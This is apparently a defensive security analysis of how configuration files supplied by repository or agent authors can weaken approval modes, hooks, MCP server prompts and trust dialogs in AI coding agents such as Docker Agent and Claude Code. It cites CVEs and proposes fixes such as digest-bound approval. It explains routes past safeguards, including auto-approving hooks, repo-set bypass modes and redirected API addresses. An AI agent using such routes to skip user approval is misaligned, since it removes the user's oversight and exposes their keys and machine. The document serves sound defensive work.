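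Hooks on later events can read much of the session. A `user_prompt_submit` hook receives the text the user typed, and a `post_tool_use` hook receives the result of each tool call. A hook's `env` setting can copy values from the user's environment variables, which often hold access keys. An author's command could send any of this to another machine without a tool call. Pressing Ctrl+C doesn't necessarily stop the author's commands, because Docker designed `session_end` hooks to run even when the user interrupts the session, so that they can clean up temporary files.

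A hook may also run a script that someone other than the hook's author wrote. Docker's examples for agent files use relative paths such as `./scripts/validate-command.sh`. Docker Agent's description of working directories suggests that it looks for the script in the directory where the user is working. If so, a user who runs their own agent inside a cloned repository will run that repository's script of the same name. Docker's examples for the personal file avoid this problem by pointing to scripts under the user's home directory.

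### An author's hook can answer a prompt for the user

When Docker Agent's approval mode would ask the user about a tool call, an ordinary `pre_tool_use` hook can approve it instead. Docker suggests using such a hook to have a second language model judge each call, so that the user has fewer prompts to answer. But an agent's file can also contain such a hook, and Docker describes no rule that gives an "allow" from the agent's author less weight than one from the user.

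Docker's description of these hooks doesn't mention strict mode, but "when the safety mode asks" seems to include it. If so, an author's file with one hook that always returns "allow" would downgrade strict mode to something close to autonomous mode. Restricted mode doesn't have this weakness because it refuses calls instead of asking about them, so the hook never runs.

When several `pre_tool_use` hooks respond to the same call, deny beats ask and ask beats allow, so a user's hook can overrule an author's. But just before Docker Agent shows a prompt, it runs any `permission_request` hooks, which can also return "allow". The next table shows what the documentation implies for `git push` in strict mode.

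| The user's protection | Author's `pre_tool_use` hook allows | Author's `permission_request` hook also allows |
|---|---|---|
| strict mode only | **allow** | **allow** |
| an ask rule | ask | unclear |
| a `pre_tool_use` hook that returns "ask" | ask | unclear |
| a `tool_guard` hook that returns "ask" | ask | ask |
| a deny rule | deny | deny |

Docker says that an ask rule skips ordinary `pre_tool_use` hooks, but doesn't clearly say whether `permission_request` hooks still run. It says a request from a `tool_guard` hook skips both, so the guard is the safer choice here too.

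A `pre_tool_use` hook can rewrite a call as well as approve it, so a configuration's author might try to get a harmless command past the rules and then use the hook to replace it with a forbidden one. Docker Agent prevents this by checking the guards and permission rules again after a rewrite.

Docker could fix the approval problem by accepting only "deny" and "ask" from hooks in an agent's file. Those hooks could still add checks, but only the user's own hooks could remove a prompt. A team that shares a judging model through its agent file would lose automatic approvals until each member copied the hook into their personal file. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because a hook that approves calls has the same effect as an allow rule but is harder to read.

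### Claude Code's hooks and what the user agreed to

Claude Code runs a repository's hooks only after the user trusts the folder, but for a time the trust dialog didn't explain what accepting it would do. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) gave a test project a startup hook that opened the calculator. The dialog said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and the calculator opened as soon as they accepted.

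Claude Code normally asked before running a shell command, so the two researchers, from the security company Check Point, had expected a second prompt. Instead, the repository's settings could run commands in the user's shell when the user had agreed only to something else. Anthropic's fix was to strengthen the warning that the dialog shows before the user agrees.

This was the first of three flaws that Donenfeld and Vanunu reported in Claude Code. The other two concern MCP servers and the address Claude Code sends its requests to. The severity scores below come from ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*. The security company Aviatrix lists the affected versions for the MCP flaw, and HackerNoon's *Claude Code Security Analysis* (2026) lists them for the address flaw.

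| Flaw | Identifier | Reported | Fixed | Affected versions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hooks | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | not given | 8.7 |
| MCP approval | CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | before 1.0.111 | 8.7 |
| service address | CVE-2026-21852 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | before 2.0.65 | 5.3 |

A repository can also turn off hooks that a user already has. Any settings file can contain the `disableAllHooks` key, and according to Anthropic, setting it to `true` outside managed settings turns off the user's hooks along with the project's. A user who relies on a personal hook to block dangerous commands could therefore lose it in a repository that sets this key, or by setting the key themselves because they don't trust the project's hooks. If the repository set it, passing `false` with `--settings` should restore the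 hook, since command-line settings outrank the repository's.

Limits on where hooks can send data have a similar weakness. Claude Code hooks can make web requests, and `allowedHttpHookUrls` restricts the addresses they may contact. Claude Code merges this list across settings files, so a repository could apparently weaken the user's restriction by adding its own address.

### The command that starts an MCP server

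When an MCP server is a program on the user's machine, the configuration contains the command that starts it. The framework must run that command before it can list the server's tools, so requiring approval for tool calls doesn't prevent the command from running. The command runs even if it doesn't start a working server.

Cursor CLI once ran commands from a project's configuration without warning the user. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025), a repository could include an MCP configuration in `.cursor/mcp.json`, and Cursor CLI ran the command in it as soon as a user opened the project. This let the repository's author run code on the user's machine. The entry gives a severity of 8.8 and lists build 2025.09.17-25b418f as the fix. That build also fixed CVE-2025-61592, in which a project's file overrode Cursor's global settings. The CVE-2025-64109 entry doesn't say whether Cursor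 added a prompt or stopped reading `.cursor/mcp.json`.

Claude Code asked users to approve a project's MCP servers, but a repository could bypass this step. Two settings, `enableAllProjectMcpServers` and `enabledMcpjsonServers`, approve the servers in advance so that users who have already agreed to them aren't asked again. Claude Code accepted both from the repository's own settings file. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tested this, their command ran while the trust dialog was still on the screen. Anthropic's fix for this vulnerability, CVE-2025-59536, prevents MCP servers from starting before the user approves them, even if the repository's files contain these settings.

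In a folder the user hasn't trusted, Claude Code now ignores both settings in the shared project file. Once the user trusts the folder, they apply again, and a repository can approve all its own servers, so the decision to trust the folder also covers each command. Under the general order of precedence, a `false` in the user's personal file doesn't prevent this, because the shared project file outranks it. A `false` in the project's local file overrides `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, but the repository can still approve servers by name with the other setting.

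Rejections are more dependable, because Claude Code doesn't connect to a server that any settings file lists under `disabledMcpjsonServers`, whatever the other files contain. But the user has to know the server's name, which the repository's author chooses. The `deniedMcpServers` key can match the launch command instead, but the match must be exact, so a small change to the command's arguments would get past it.

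An allow list can also match the command that starts a server. Once a list contains a command entry, every local server has to match one, and a familiar name is no longer enough. Anthropic advises organisations to deploy the list as managed settings, with a key that makes Claude Code ignore the other lists, because otherwise it merges entries from every file.

### Scripts that fetch credentials

Some companies issue access keys that expire after a few minutes or hours. A credential helper is a command that fetches a new one, for example from a password vault. Claude Code has five settings for such commands, and Anthropic allows all of them in any settings file:

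| Setting | When Claude Code runs the command |
|---|---|
| `apiKeyHelper` | when it needs a key, after five minutes by default, and after some rejected requests |
| `awsAuthRefresh` | when a check of the user's Amazon credentials fails |
| `awsCredentialExport` | whenever it needs Amazon credentials, without checking the existing ones |
| `gcpAuthRefresh` | when the user's Google Cloud credentials have expired or can't be loaded |
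| `otelHeadersHelper` | at startup and periodically after that |

Teams have good reason to share these settings, because everyone on a project may use the same vault. But if a repository's author supplies one, the author's command runs with the user's authority, often several times in a session. `apiKeyHelper` also lets the author choose the credential, because Claude Code sends whatever the command prints as the key for its model requests. The author could supply their own key, and the user's requests would go out under the author's account.

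Anthropic says that in interactive sessions, Claude Code doesn't run a repository's `apiKeyHelper` until the user accepts the trust prompt. Anthropic doesn't mention this condition in its entries for the other four settings, though it may apply there too. Reviewers of a repository should treat all five as commands that will run.

### Variables and addresses

An environment variable is a named value that a program reads when it runs. It may only turn off a feature, but it can also determine which server receives the user's data. Claude Code sends its model requests to the address in `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, and a project's settings file can contain environment variables.

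Donenfeld and Vanunu set this address to a program on their own machine that recorded the traffic. Claude Code sent several requests before they answered the trust dialog, and each contained their full API key. The requests also seemed to include file names from the repository and recent commit messages. A repository's author could therefore have collected the key of anyone who started Claude Code in the folder, including people who then refused to trust it. Anthropic fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2026-21852, by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it sends any API requests.

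ThaiCERT lists this flaw at 5.3, the lowest severity of the three, but Aviatrix puts it at 7.5. No command ran on the user's machine, but the damage could spread beyond it because API keys can belong to a shared workspace where colleagues store files. Donenfeld and Vanunu created a workspace for the test and obtained the contents of uploaded files with a single key. They conclude that a thief could also delete a team's files or use up its credit.

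The fix delays the request but doesn't prevent a repository from choosing the address. According to Anthropic, once the user trusts the folder, most of the project's environment variables apply and replace any of the same name set in the user's shell. Anthropic's published list of variables that project files can never set doesn't include `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, though Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete.

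This matters most when Claude Code runs from a script. The `-p` flag runs it non-interactively, without the trust dialog, and Anthropic says that a project's variables then apply at startup. If Claude Code accepts the service address from a repository in this mode, running it in an unfamiliar repository will send the key to the repository author's server without anyone's consent. The documentation implies this but doesn't state it, so it needs a test with a fake key. Until then, a script can set the correct address with `--settings`, which outranks the repository's files.

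Anthropic is more cautious with plugin marketplaces, the catalogues from which Claude Code installs extensions. In a folder the user hasn't trusted, Claude Code ignores a repository's marketplaces even with `-p`. Applying the same rule to the service address would protect scripts without a dialog.

The variables that project files can't set show how many ways there are to redirect a program. They include:

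- `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR`, which chooses the folder where Claude Code keeps its own files. A repository that could set it might point Claude Code at a folder in the clone and supply its own "personal" settings.
- Windows variables such as `ComSpec`, which influence which programs Claude Code starts.
- Variables that hold the user's claude.ai sign-in.
- Variables that turn on telemetry (automatic reports about the program's use) or choose where it goes.

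A repository can still supply a few values that turn off telemetry reporting. Relative to the user's own settings, this works like a tighten-only merge, because an untrusted repository can reduce what Claude Code sends but can't increase it.

### Choosing a defence for each setting

| Defence | Example in Claude Code | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ignore the repository's value | `processWrapper`, a command placed in front of background processes | little, but teams can't share the setting |
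| ask about each command | MCP servers in an interactive terminal | the user approves a harmful command |
| wait until the user trusts the folder | `apiKeyHelper` | one approval activates everything |
| bar particular variables | `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` | a dangerous variable is missing from the list |

Ignoring the value protects users best, because it doesn't depend on their attention. This protection also has to cover some settings that don't obviously contain commands. For example, Claude Code's `pluginConfigs` key stores a user's answers to a plugin's setup questions. Claude Code inserts those answers into the plugin's hooks and MCP configuration, so it doesn't accept them from a repository.

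The main objection is that teams need to share hooks and servers. Anthropic says that in cloud threads that belong to a project, Claude Code applies none of a repository's permission rules, hooks or environment variables, so teams have to configure them another way. Anthropic evidently considers that inconvenience acceptable there. A developer working on their own machine may find the same restriction excessive, especially if the hooks only format code.

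If the agent asks the user to approve each command, a team can keep its shared hooks, but the prompt is useful only if the user can judge what it shows. A command such as `./scripts/setup.sh` doesn't show what the script contains. The approval must also come from the user, because otherwise a repository can supply both the command and the approval, as happened in CVE-2025-59536.

An agent should at least wait until the user trusts a folder before applying any of the folder's settings in this group, because a trust dialog can't protect the user from something that has already happened. Waiting for trust is weak as the only defence, because a user who trusts a folder to run its tests has not necessarily agreed to send their model requests through the author's server.

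To block dangerous variables individually, developers have to anticipate every one. Before Claude Code version 2.1.251, a repository could choose where Claude Code wrote some of its files, and before version 2.1.282 it could choose where most telemetry went. A list of permitted variables would be safer. Anthropic already classifies some variables as safe, including those for timeouts and feature switches, and lets them apply at startup from any file. Claude Code could accept only these from a repository by default and ask the user about any others by name. Projects that set variables for their own build tools would cause an extra prompt, but Claude Code would show the user a changed service address before sending any data to it.

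Docker Agent's documentation describes none of these defences for hooks. Showing users an agent's hook commands before its first run would be a modest start. It would help most with agents from a registry, whose files users are least likely to have read.

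## Asking the user to trust a folder or an agent

Claude Code, VS Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all ask whether the user trusts an unfamiliar folder. Until the user agrees, they ignore some or all of the folder's configuration. Afterwards they apply it, except for any settings that a folder may never change.

Precedence rules can't replace this question, because often only the user knows whether a colleague or a stranger is behind the folder.

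### What waits for the answer

| Program | What it holds back before consent | What applies anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | allow rules, extra working directories, plugin marketplaces, hooks, most environment variables | deny and ask rules, environment variables classed as safe |
| VS Code | tasks, debugging, some of the folder's settings and extensions | reading and editing files |
| Codex CLI | all the project's configuration files | the user's own configuration |
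| Gemini CLI | the project's settings and `.env` file | the user's own settings, with a prompt before every tool call |

Waiting to trust a project causes a team little inconvenience. According to Anthropic, someone who has cloned a shared project but not yet trusted it still sees prompts for commands that the team's file allows, and doesn't get plugins from the marketplaces listed there. Both problems disappear once they trust the project.

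In an untrusted folder, Claude Code applies the repository's deny rules immediately, while Codex skips the project's files, including any restrictions they contain. Gemini CLI also skips them, but compensates by asking the user about every call.

Trusting a folder can also affect files outside it. In Claude Code, a repository can list additional working directories in `permissions.additionalDirectories`, and this setting takes effect once the user trusts the folder. A user who accepts because the folder contains nothing valuable may therefore give the agent access to valuable files elsewhere.

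Anthropic's list of settings that take effect only after the user grants trust doesn't include the approval mode. This may make no difference if the session can't begin until the user has answered the trust prompt. But reading the mode before the prompt caused a vulnerability in Claude Code, because the program used the mode to decide whether to show the prompt.

### The question has to come before the configuration

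A safe startup looks like this:

```
start(folder):
    settings = managed, command-line and personal settings
    if the user's own trust record does not list the folder:
        ask the user and wait for the answer
    if the user trusts the folder:
        add the folder's settings
```

A framework can also apply a folder's restrictions before asking the user whether to trust the folder, as long as those restrictions can only tighten the user's settings and don't affect the question itself.

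The framework uses only the user's own settings and trust record to determine whether to ask the user to trust a folder. If the folder's contents could affect this check, a malicious author could turn the question off.

The framework must also wait for the user's answer before acting on the configuration. In two of the flaws that Donenfeld and Vanunu found, Claude Code acted on a repository's MCP command or service address while the dialog was still open, so refusing came too late.

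The trust record must be stored where the folder's author can't write to it. If Claude Code kept its record inside the project instead of in the user's home directory, a repository's author could include a record that the user had already agreed.

A user can change Claude Code's working directory mid-session with the `/cd` command, and since version 2.1.246 the program reads both project settings files from the new directory. Anthropic's settings page doesn't say whether Claude Code asks about trust again after the move. If Claude Code doesn't ask, a user who starts in their own project and moves into a stranger's could load the stranger's settings without first being asked to trust the folder. Moving a session into a test folder with one harmless allow rule would show whether it asks.

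### CVE-2026-33068: a repository that turned off the question

Before version 2.1.53, Claude Code worked out the approval mode from all the settings files, including the repository's, and then decided whether to show the trust dialog. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), a repository could set the mode to `bypassPermissions` in its committed file, and Claude Code would silently skip the dialog when the user first opened the folder, leaving them in a permissive mode they hadn't agreed to.

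The repository's content affected the decision whether to trust that content. The record classifies the fault as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision. It doesn't explain why the mode affected the trust dialog, but one plausible reason for skipping the dialog is convenience, since someone who starts Claude Code in bypass mode inside a disposable container wants no questions. The mistake would then have been to treat a mode chosen by the repository as if the user had chosen it.

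The record rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10, or "high", on the CVSS 4.0 scale. An attacker needed no existing access, and the victim had to do little more than open the folder. When the CVE Program published the record on 20 March 2026, CISA listed no exploitation in its attached assessment and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, but rated the technical impact as total. The record links to an advisory in Anthropic's code repository that confirms the flaw, so the evidence comes from the vendor. The record doesn't describe how the patch works.

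Claude Code needed both the trust check before it reads a folder's settings and the later rule, in force since version 2.1.257, that bars `bypassPermissions` from project files. The later rule would have blocked this attack on its own, but any other setting that influenced the dialog would have brought the problem back. Checking trust first protects against all such settings, but it doesn't limit what a folder can do after the user accepts. People using versions between the two fixes could therefore still get bypass mode by accepting the dialog.

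### Working out who owns the local file

Claude Code applies the allow rules in `.claude/settings.local.json` without the trust step if git doesn't track the file. If git does track it, they apply only after the trust step, like the rules in the shared file. The reasoning is that a clone contains only tracked files, so an untracked file must have come from the user.

Claude Code helps keep the inference accurate by adding the file's name to the user's global git exclude list the first time it writes the file in a repository that doesn't already ignore it. This keeps the file out of future commits in every repository. Claude Code usually creates the file when a user answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule there. Users who create the file by hand have to exclude it themselves.

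| How the file got there | Does git track it? | Allow rules | Right owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user chose "don't ask again" | no | apply at once | yes |
| a stranger committed it | yes | wait for trust | yes |
| the user committed it by accident | yes | wait for trust | no, but harmless |
| it came in a copied folder, with git's own data | no | **apply at once** | no |

A user who commits the file by accident only has to answer a question. The last row is a downgrade. Git leaves untracked files out of a clone, but a zip archive or a shared drive can contain the whole working folder, including those files. Under the rule as Anthropic states it, the allow rules in such a folder would apply before the user had trusted anything. This prediction needs testing, since Claude Code may make other checks.

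Claude Code checks file ownership, but Anthropic describes the check only as a way to choose where to keep the local file. The file normally stays at the repository's root, unless another account owns the root or its `.git` or `.claude` entry. The check wouldn't detect most unpacked archives, because their files usually belong to the account that unpacked them.

Saved approvals also apply more widely than the prompt suggests. According to Anthropic, a rule saved at the root of a repository applies to later sessions anywhere in it, including subfolders and worktrees, which are additional working copies of the repository, often on other branches. If a user permanently allows `npm test` on their own branch and then opens a stranger's proposed changes in a worktree, the approval still covers the command, even though the stranger may have changed what the tests do. Permission to edit files lasts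 only until the session ends.

Anyone checking which approvals are active may have to look at two local files. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code kept the local file in the folder where the session started. It still reads a file left there by an older version, and applies the permission rules from both that file and the current one.

Storing a user's approvals in their home directory would remove most of this guesswork. Claude Code writes these rules itself, so it is clear at that moment who approved them. Saving the rules in the project loses that information, and Claude Code later has to infer it from git. Users could no longer edit one project's rules in that project's folder, but that seems a minor loss.

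### Docker Agent relies on the user to look first

Docker's documentation describes no trust prompt for Docker Agent, and Docker leaves it to users to review third-party configurations. A user who names a configuration on the command line expresses some trust in it, but a user who types `docker agent run` without a name may not have chosen a configuration at all.

Docker Agent has two features that help users follow this advice. With the `--agent-picker` flag, it shows a list of agents before starting one, and pressing `?` opens a preview of the selected agent's YAML. Docker also documents `docker agent debug config`, which prints a configuration with its defaults filled in and its references resolved. This output is more useful than the raw file when the file omits a setting that has a default.

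A related command, `docker agent debug toolsets`, lists the tools that each agent exposes. Using it to inspect a stranger's agent may run a command the agent's author chose, because listing a local MCP server's tools means starting the server. Docker doesn't discuss this risk, and until someone tests it, it is safer to read the configuration first.

Docker Agent could show a simple trust prompt the first time it runs a configuration from a URL, a registry or an unfamiliar folder. The prompt would list the configuration's approval mode, allow rules, hooks and MCP commands, and Docker Agent would wait for the user's answer. Users who run only their own agents would rarely see it.

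### Runs with nobody to ask

Automated runs, such as those started by a scheduled job or a build server, have no one to answer a trust question, so the framework has to assume an answer.

How far Claude Code trusts a project depends on how it is run. In non-interactive runs with `-p`, it accepts the project's environment variables but not its marketplaces. A cloud session with one repository usually reads the shared settings file. An Anthropic-hosted session with several repositories reads only two plugin keys from each, ignoring permission rules, hooks and environment variables, and it doesn't load the plugins those keys name.

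Docker Agent has no trust question, but it does prompt for approval of some calls. Docker's *Running Agents Headless & in CI* explains that `--exec`, the non-interactive mode, answers "no" when a call needs approval. That default is safe, but an author's `safety: autonomous` can replace it when the user has set no mode, and Docker describes no exception for `--exec`. Unattended jobs are likely to have no user-set mode, because build servers rarely have a personal settings file. Passing `--safety restricted` in the job's command prevents the author's setting from taking effect.

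The `--sandbox` flag runs the agent inside a virtual machine, and Docker Agent then adds `--yolo` unless the user has passed `--safety` or `--yolo`. A saved `safety: strict` doesn't prevent this because it isn't a flag. By the documented order, the added `--yolo` outranks the saved setting, so the user appears to lose strict mode inside the sandbox. Docker treats the virtual machine as the protection, and tells users who want to keep approval prompts to pass `--sandbox --safety strict`.

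Docker's example GitHub job for reviewing pull requests shows how hard it is to tell whose configuration an unattended run is using. Docker advises security-sensitive projects to keep a small agent file in their own repository instead of naming one in a registry, and the example does so. But when the job runs on a pull request, GitHub's checkout action normally fetches the proposed version of the repository. Whoever opened the pull request can therefore edit the agent file used to review it, and the job runs that file with `--yolo`.

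The person could usually edit the job's own definition as well, so the agent file isn't the only weak point. Docker limits the damage by giving the job read-only access to the repository, a single API key and a machine that GitHub discards afterwards. A project could also load the agent file from its main branch, so that contributors can't edit the agent that reviews their changes.

### Agents served to other programs

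Docker Agent can also run as a server that takes requests from other programs through MCP, a chat interface compatible with OpenAI's, or A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents from different frameworks. The person who started the server may be away when a request arrives, and the request may come from someone else.

Docker's release notes for version 1.126.0 describe a substantial hardening of these servers. The current documentation gives different rules for different ways of running an agent:

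| How the agent runs | Mode if nobody has chosen one | What an author's `autonomous` does |
|---|---|---|
| `run --exec` | older default, with prompts refused | takes effect |
| `serve a2a` | restricted | stops the server from starting |
| `serve chat` | restricted | not stated |
| `serve mcp --http` | restricted | not stated |
| `serve mcp` without `--http` | not stated | not stated |

A2A has the clearest rule. According to Docker's *A2A Protocol*, an agent's file can choose strict, balanced or restricted mode, but only the `--safety autonomous` flag can turn on autonomous mode. If the file sets `safety: autonomous`, startup stops with a message telling the operator to pass the flag. Ordinary sessions would benefit from the same rule.

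The choice of which modes to accept makes sense on an unattended server, where nobody can answer a prompt. Every "ask" becomes a refusal, so balanced mode gives the same results as restricted mode, and strict mode refuses every call that reaches it. An author therefore can't loosen the restricted default by declaring any of these three modes. Strict is also tighter than restricted here, although the two have no simple order in interactive sessions. The release notes mention "ordered concrete safety policies" without giving the order, but an unattended server can use such an order without causing a downgrade.

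The argument covers only the mode. The author's file can also contain allow rules, which work even in restricted mode, or combine balanced mode with a `pre_tool_use` hook that approves calls. Docker doesn't say that its servers ignore either the rules or the hook, so the ban on `autonomous` may be easier to bypass than it looks. Passing `--safety restricted` would stop the hook from approving calls but leave the allow rules in effect. A `tool_guard` hook in the operator's own file would cover both.

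Docker's *Chat Server* gives the order of precedence for the chat interface as the `--safety` flag, the selected agent's setting, the setting for the whole configuration, and finally restricted mode. Docker's *MCP Mode* gives the same order for MCP over HTTP. Neither page says that an author's `autonomous` setting stops the server. The release notes describe one central method for choosing the mode of served agents, which suggests that the A2A rule may apply everywhere, but an operator shouldn't depend on that.

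These orders don't include the user's saved mode or aliases. Someone who has set `safety: strict` in their personal file and expects it to cover every agent on the machine should therefore pass the flag when serving an agent.

MCP without HTTP needs particular care because another program starts the agent directly. Docker says `--safety` has no effect in this case. Its example for the Claude Desktop app names an agent in a registry, so the app can start a configuration the user has never opened. Docker's page doesn't specify which approval mode applies or who would answer a prompt.

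Continuing an earlier conversation could undo a server's restrictions if the old approval mode came back with it. For A2A, Docker Agent keeps the stored mode or tightens it to the server's limit. The chat server uses a tighten-only merge, keeping the stricter of the conversation's mode and its own. Docker also separates A2A conversations from sessions that a user started at the keyboard, so an A2A client can't resume one of those sessions even with a matching identifier. Otherwise, a remote program might have been able to continue a session that the user had put in autonomous mode.

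The servers also check who is sending requests. By default they accept connections only from the same machine. To listen on a wider network, an operator has to set a password-like token or pass the `--insecure-no-auth` flag. These checks keep strangers from using the agent, but they don't protect the operator from the agent's author, whose configuration is already running inside the server.

### Do people read the question?

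A trust dialog protects people only if some of them refuse when they should. Anthropic's settings documentation and Docker's pages on permissions and unattended runs don't report how often users refuse, how long they look at a prompt or what they understand by it. Docker recommends its balanced mode partly to reduce "prompt fatigue", but cites no measurement of the fatigue or of how much the mode reduces it.

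Donenfeld and Vanunu wrongly expected a second prompt after accepting Claude Code's trust dialog. Two people can't show how common this mistake is, but they were security researchers looking for this kind of problem. If the wording misled them, it probably misled others. Anthropic's settings documentation doesn't show that people understand the strengthened warning any better.

An approval rate alone would not show whether a trust dialog helps people spot malicious folders. If one folder in a thousand is malicious, a person who accepts every dialog without reading it makes the right choice 999 times out of 1,000. A useful experiment would give developers an ordinary task in several repositories, put a harmless but suspicious hook in one of them, and compare how often they refuse to trust each repository. If they refused the suspicious one no more often than the others, the dialog would not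 be giving them a useful warning, even if they said they read it carefully.

Surveys of public repositories could help show how many more prompts users would see under stricter rules. Asking about each hook or server would add few prompts if most committed agent settings contain only a few narrow allow rules. If most contain hooks and several MCP servers, users would see many more, which would strengthen the case for asking only once. The documentation for Claude Code and Docker Agent doesn't give these counts.

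### One broad question or several narrow ones

A repository's settings might contain a hook that formats code, two MCP servers, a credential helper, a new address for model requests and a list of allow rules. Saying yes to a single trust question could activate all of these, while asking about each one separately would require six decisions before the user had done any work.

The best argument for asking a single trust question is that users who trust a project often run its code anyway. Anyone who runs `npm test` in a stranger's repository lets its author run a program with the user's permissions. That program could read files or steal keys as easily as a hook could. For such a user, five more questions about settings would add work but little safety.

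Many people, however, open a repository without intending to run anything. They want the agent to explain the code or help them decide whether it is safe. Others run the code only in a container, while the agent runs on their own machine. For these users, a hook or a redirected address gives the repository's author additional power. A broad question is also hard to refuse, because a developer who needs the team's allow rules has to accept the credential helper too, and will probably accept both.

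A better arrangement would separate settings by what they can do. The framework could apply restrictions without asking, as Claude Code does with deny rules. It could ask one question to cover allow rules and ordinary preferences. For any setting that starts a command or chooses where data goes, it could show the exact command or address and keep that setting off until the user turned it on. In the example, the user would answer one general question and see five other items on the same screen, which they could ignore without delaying the session.

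This would require some extra setup for each new team member. An organisation could avoid most of it by approving its own hooks and servers in managed settings. Small teams and open-source projects have no managed settings, so their members would have to approve each item themselves. That seems acceptable for settings that run a command on someone else's machine, especially as each person would normally do it only once per project.

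Users need to be able to refuse trust and still use the tool, however many trust prompts they see. Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and VS Code can keep working in an untrusted folder without applying the project's settings. Someone who is unsure can then refuse, read the code with the agent's help, and decide later.

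## Changes made after the user has approved a configuration

A user who approves a configuration has, at best, read the version that existed at the time. Suppose someone reads an agent from a registry on Monday and finds nothing worrying. If the publisher adds a startup hook on Tuesday, it runs when the user types the same command as before on Wednesday. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the machine uses a different version from the one the user checked.

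Changes after approval can also come from sources other than the publisher. A colleague can edit a shared repository, the agent can edit files on the user's machine, and a saved session can restore a setting that the user has since changed.

### Tags can move, but digests can't

ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard* divides a registry reference into three parts: the registry, the repository, and a tag or digest. The last part selects the version:

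```
docker.io/myorg/coder:v1                  # tag
docker.io/myorg/coder@sha256:44117e73…    # digest, shortened here
```

A tag is a label that the publisher can move to new content at any time. A reference without a tag has the same problem, because Docker Agent reads `myorg/coder` as `myorg/coder:latest`. A digest is calculated from the content, so an edited file has a different digest and can't replace the original.

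Docker's *Sharing agents*, an older page, presents movable tags as a convenience because everyone gets a publisher's new version of an agent the next time they pull it or restart their client. An operator can also start Docker Agent's API server with `--pull-interval 10`, which makes it fetch the agent again and refresh the definition every ten minutes while it runs.

Docker's documentation describes no trust prompt for Docker Agent, either initially or when a tagged agent changes. It mentions only a startup warning for external references, such as sub-agents, that use a tag. The warning responds to the use of a tag, so it appears whether or not the content has changed. Publishing two harmless versions under one tag and running the agent after each would confirm this.

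Aliases can make the problem worse. In one of Docker's examples, the user registers `coder` as an alias for `myorg/coder` and adds `--yolo`. The alias outranks the author's settings because the user wrote it. But the user chose autonomous mode for the agent they knew at the time, and every later version published as `latest` gets the same mode. An alias with a permissive mode should therefore name a digest.

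### What a digest or signature proves

A publisher who signs an agent with a private key signs a statement containing the agent's full reference and the digest of its YAML. When a user runs `docker agent share pull` with `--key`, the command checks that the signature matches the key, that the YAML matches the digest, and that the reference is the one the user requested. The last check rejects a signed agent that someone has copied to another repository or tag.

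The next table shows what the user gets after approving one version of `myorg/coder:v1`.

| Later event | Tag only | Tag with signature check | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| the publisher signs and pushes a new version | new version | new version | approved version |
| an intruder without the key replaces the file | intruder's version | error | approved version |
| an intruder restores an older signed version | older version | older version | approved version |

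Docker acknowledges the weakness in the last row and recommends digests to anyone who needs protection against it.

A signature connects the file to a key and a digest identifies its exact content, but neither shows that the settings are safe, since a file with `safety: autonomous` can have both. Pinning the file to a digest also blocks security fixes until the user chooses a new version.

The signature check is easy to miss because Docker's command reference lists `--key` for `share push` and `share pull`, but not for `run`. Programs that embed Docker Agent can verify an agent every time they read it. Someone at the command line can pull the agent with the key, read the saved file, and run that file instead of the registry reference. This also prevents a later change to the tag from affecting the main configuration.

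In a registry reference, the digest after the `@` sign is that of the manifest, the small record that describes the whole package. The digest that `share pull --key` prints is the wrong one to use there because it covers only the YAML. Docker tells users to copy the manifest digest from the registry or read it with `docker buildx imagetools inspect`.

Even a pinned configuration can depend on things that change, such as a sub-agent named by tag, skills (extra instructions for particular tasks) from a web address, or a remote MCP server. Docker avoids the problem for instruction files by copying their contents into the package when the author publishes it. For the other items, a reviewer has to follow each reference and pin it where possible.

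### CVE-2025-54136: an approval that survived a change

Cursor used to keep a user's approval of an MCP server even after someone changed the server's configuration. According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), a user could accept a harmless entry in a shared repository, and an attacker could later replace its command without triggering a warning or another prompt. The new command could then run on the user's machine, although the user had approved only the original.

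The attacker needed write access to a branch the user was working on, or some other way to change files on the user's machine, so the flaw matters most when an author has been compromised. *CVE-2025-54136*, a summary by Check Point, which found the flaw, says the malicious command could run every time the user opened the project.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3. The CVE entry appeared on 1 August 2025 with a severity of 7.2 out of 10, and three days later CISA listed no known exploitation. Cursor confirmed the flaw in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). MITRE's entry doesn't explain the fix, but its title suggests that a changed server definition should have required a new approval.

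### Binding approval to the exact content

The remedy is to record what the user approved, not just where it came from:

```
start(source):
    config = load(source)
    if digest(config) is not in the user's trust record:
        show config to the user and wait for an answer
        if the user refuses: stop
        save digest(config) in the trust record
    run(config)
```

The framework has to run the same copy that it checked, because the content could change if it calculated the digest and then loaded the source again. Terragrunt, a tool for managing infrastructure code, handles a similar problem when it downloads a tagged package that it hasn't stored. It looks up the tag's digest immediately before the download and fetches by that digest, so moving the tag in between doesn't change what it downloads.

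NVIDIA's *How can I guarantee the container image running my AI agent* explains that NemoClaw, the company's software for running agents in a sandbox, pins the sandbox image by digest and checks the digest of its own setup package at every launch. An automated test blocks any proposed code change that would go back to a movable tag. NVIDIA claims that this makes silent replacement of the image impossible. The claim concerns only the image, so a framework would still need to bind the user's approval to the agent's settings.

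A digest of the configuration file alone doesn't detect changes to the scripts that the file runs. If a hook runs `./scripts/setup.sh`, someone can rewrite the script without changing the configuration file. The framework should also check local scripts and the exact versions of sub-agents. These checks still can't cover a remote server or code that a script downloads when it runs.

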